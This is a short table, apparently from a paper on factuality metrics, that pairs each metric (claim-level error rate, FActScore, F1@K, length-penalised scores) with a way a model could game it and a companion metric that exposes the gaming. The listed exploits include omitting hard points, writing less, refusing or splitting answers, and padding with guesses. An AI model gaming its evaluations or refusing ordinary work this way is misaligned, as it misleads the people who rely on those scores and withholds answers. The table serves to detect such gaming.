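| Claim-level error rate | leave out the hard points | share of the expected facts that the answer covers |
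| Errors per response | write less | supported claims per response |
| Response-level error rate | refuse, or spread the content over several replies | refusal rate, and errors per finished conversation |
| FActScore with its length penalty | stop soon after ten safe claims | supported claims per response, and the share of prompts answered |
| $F_1@K$ | add guesses until $K$ claims are right | wrong claims per response, and the value of $K$ |
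| Quality score with a length penalty | cut text until the lost points outweigh the saved penalty | unadjusted score and mean length |
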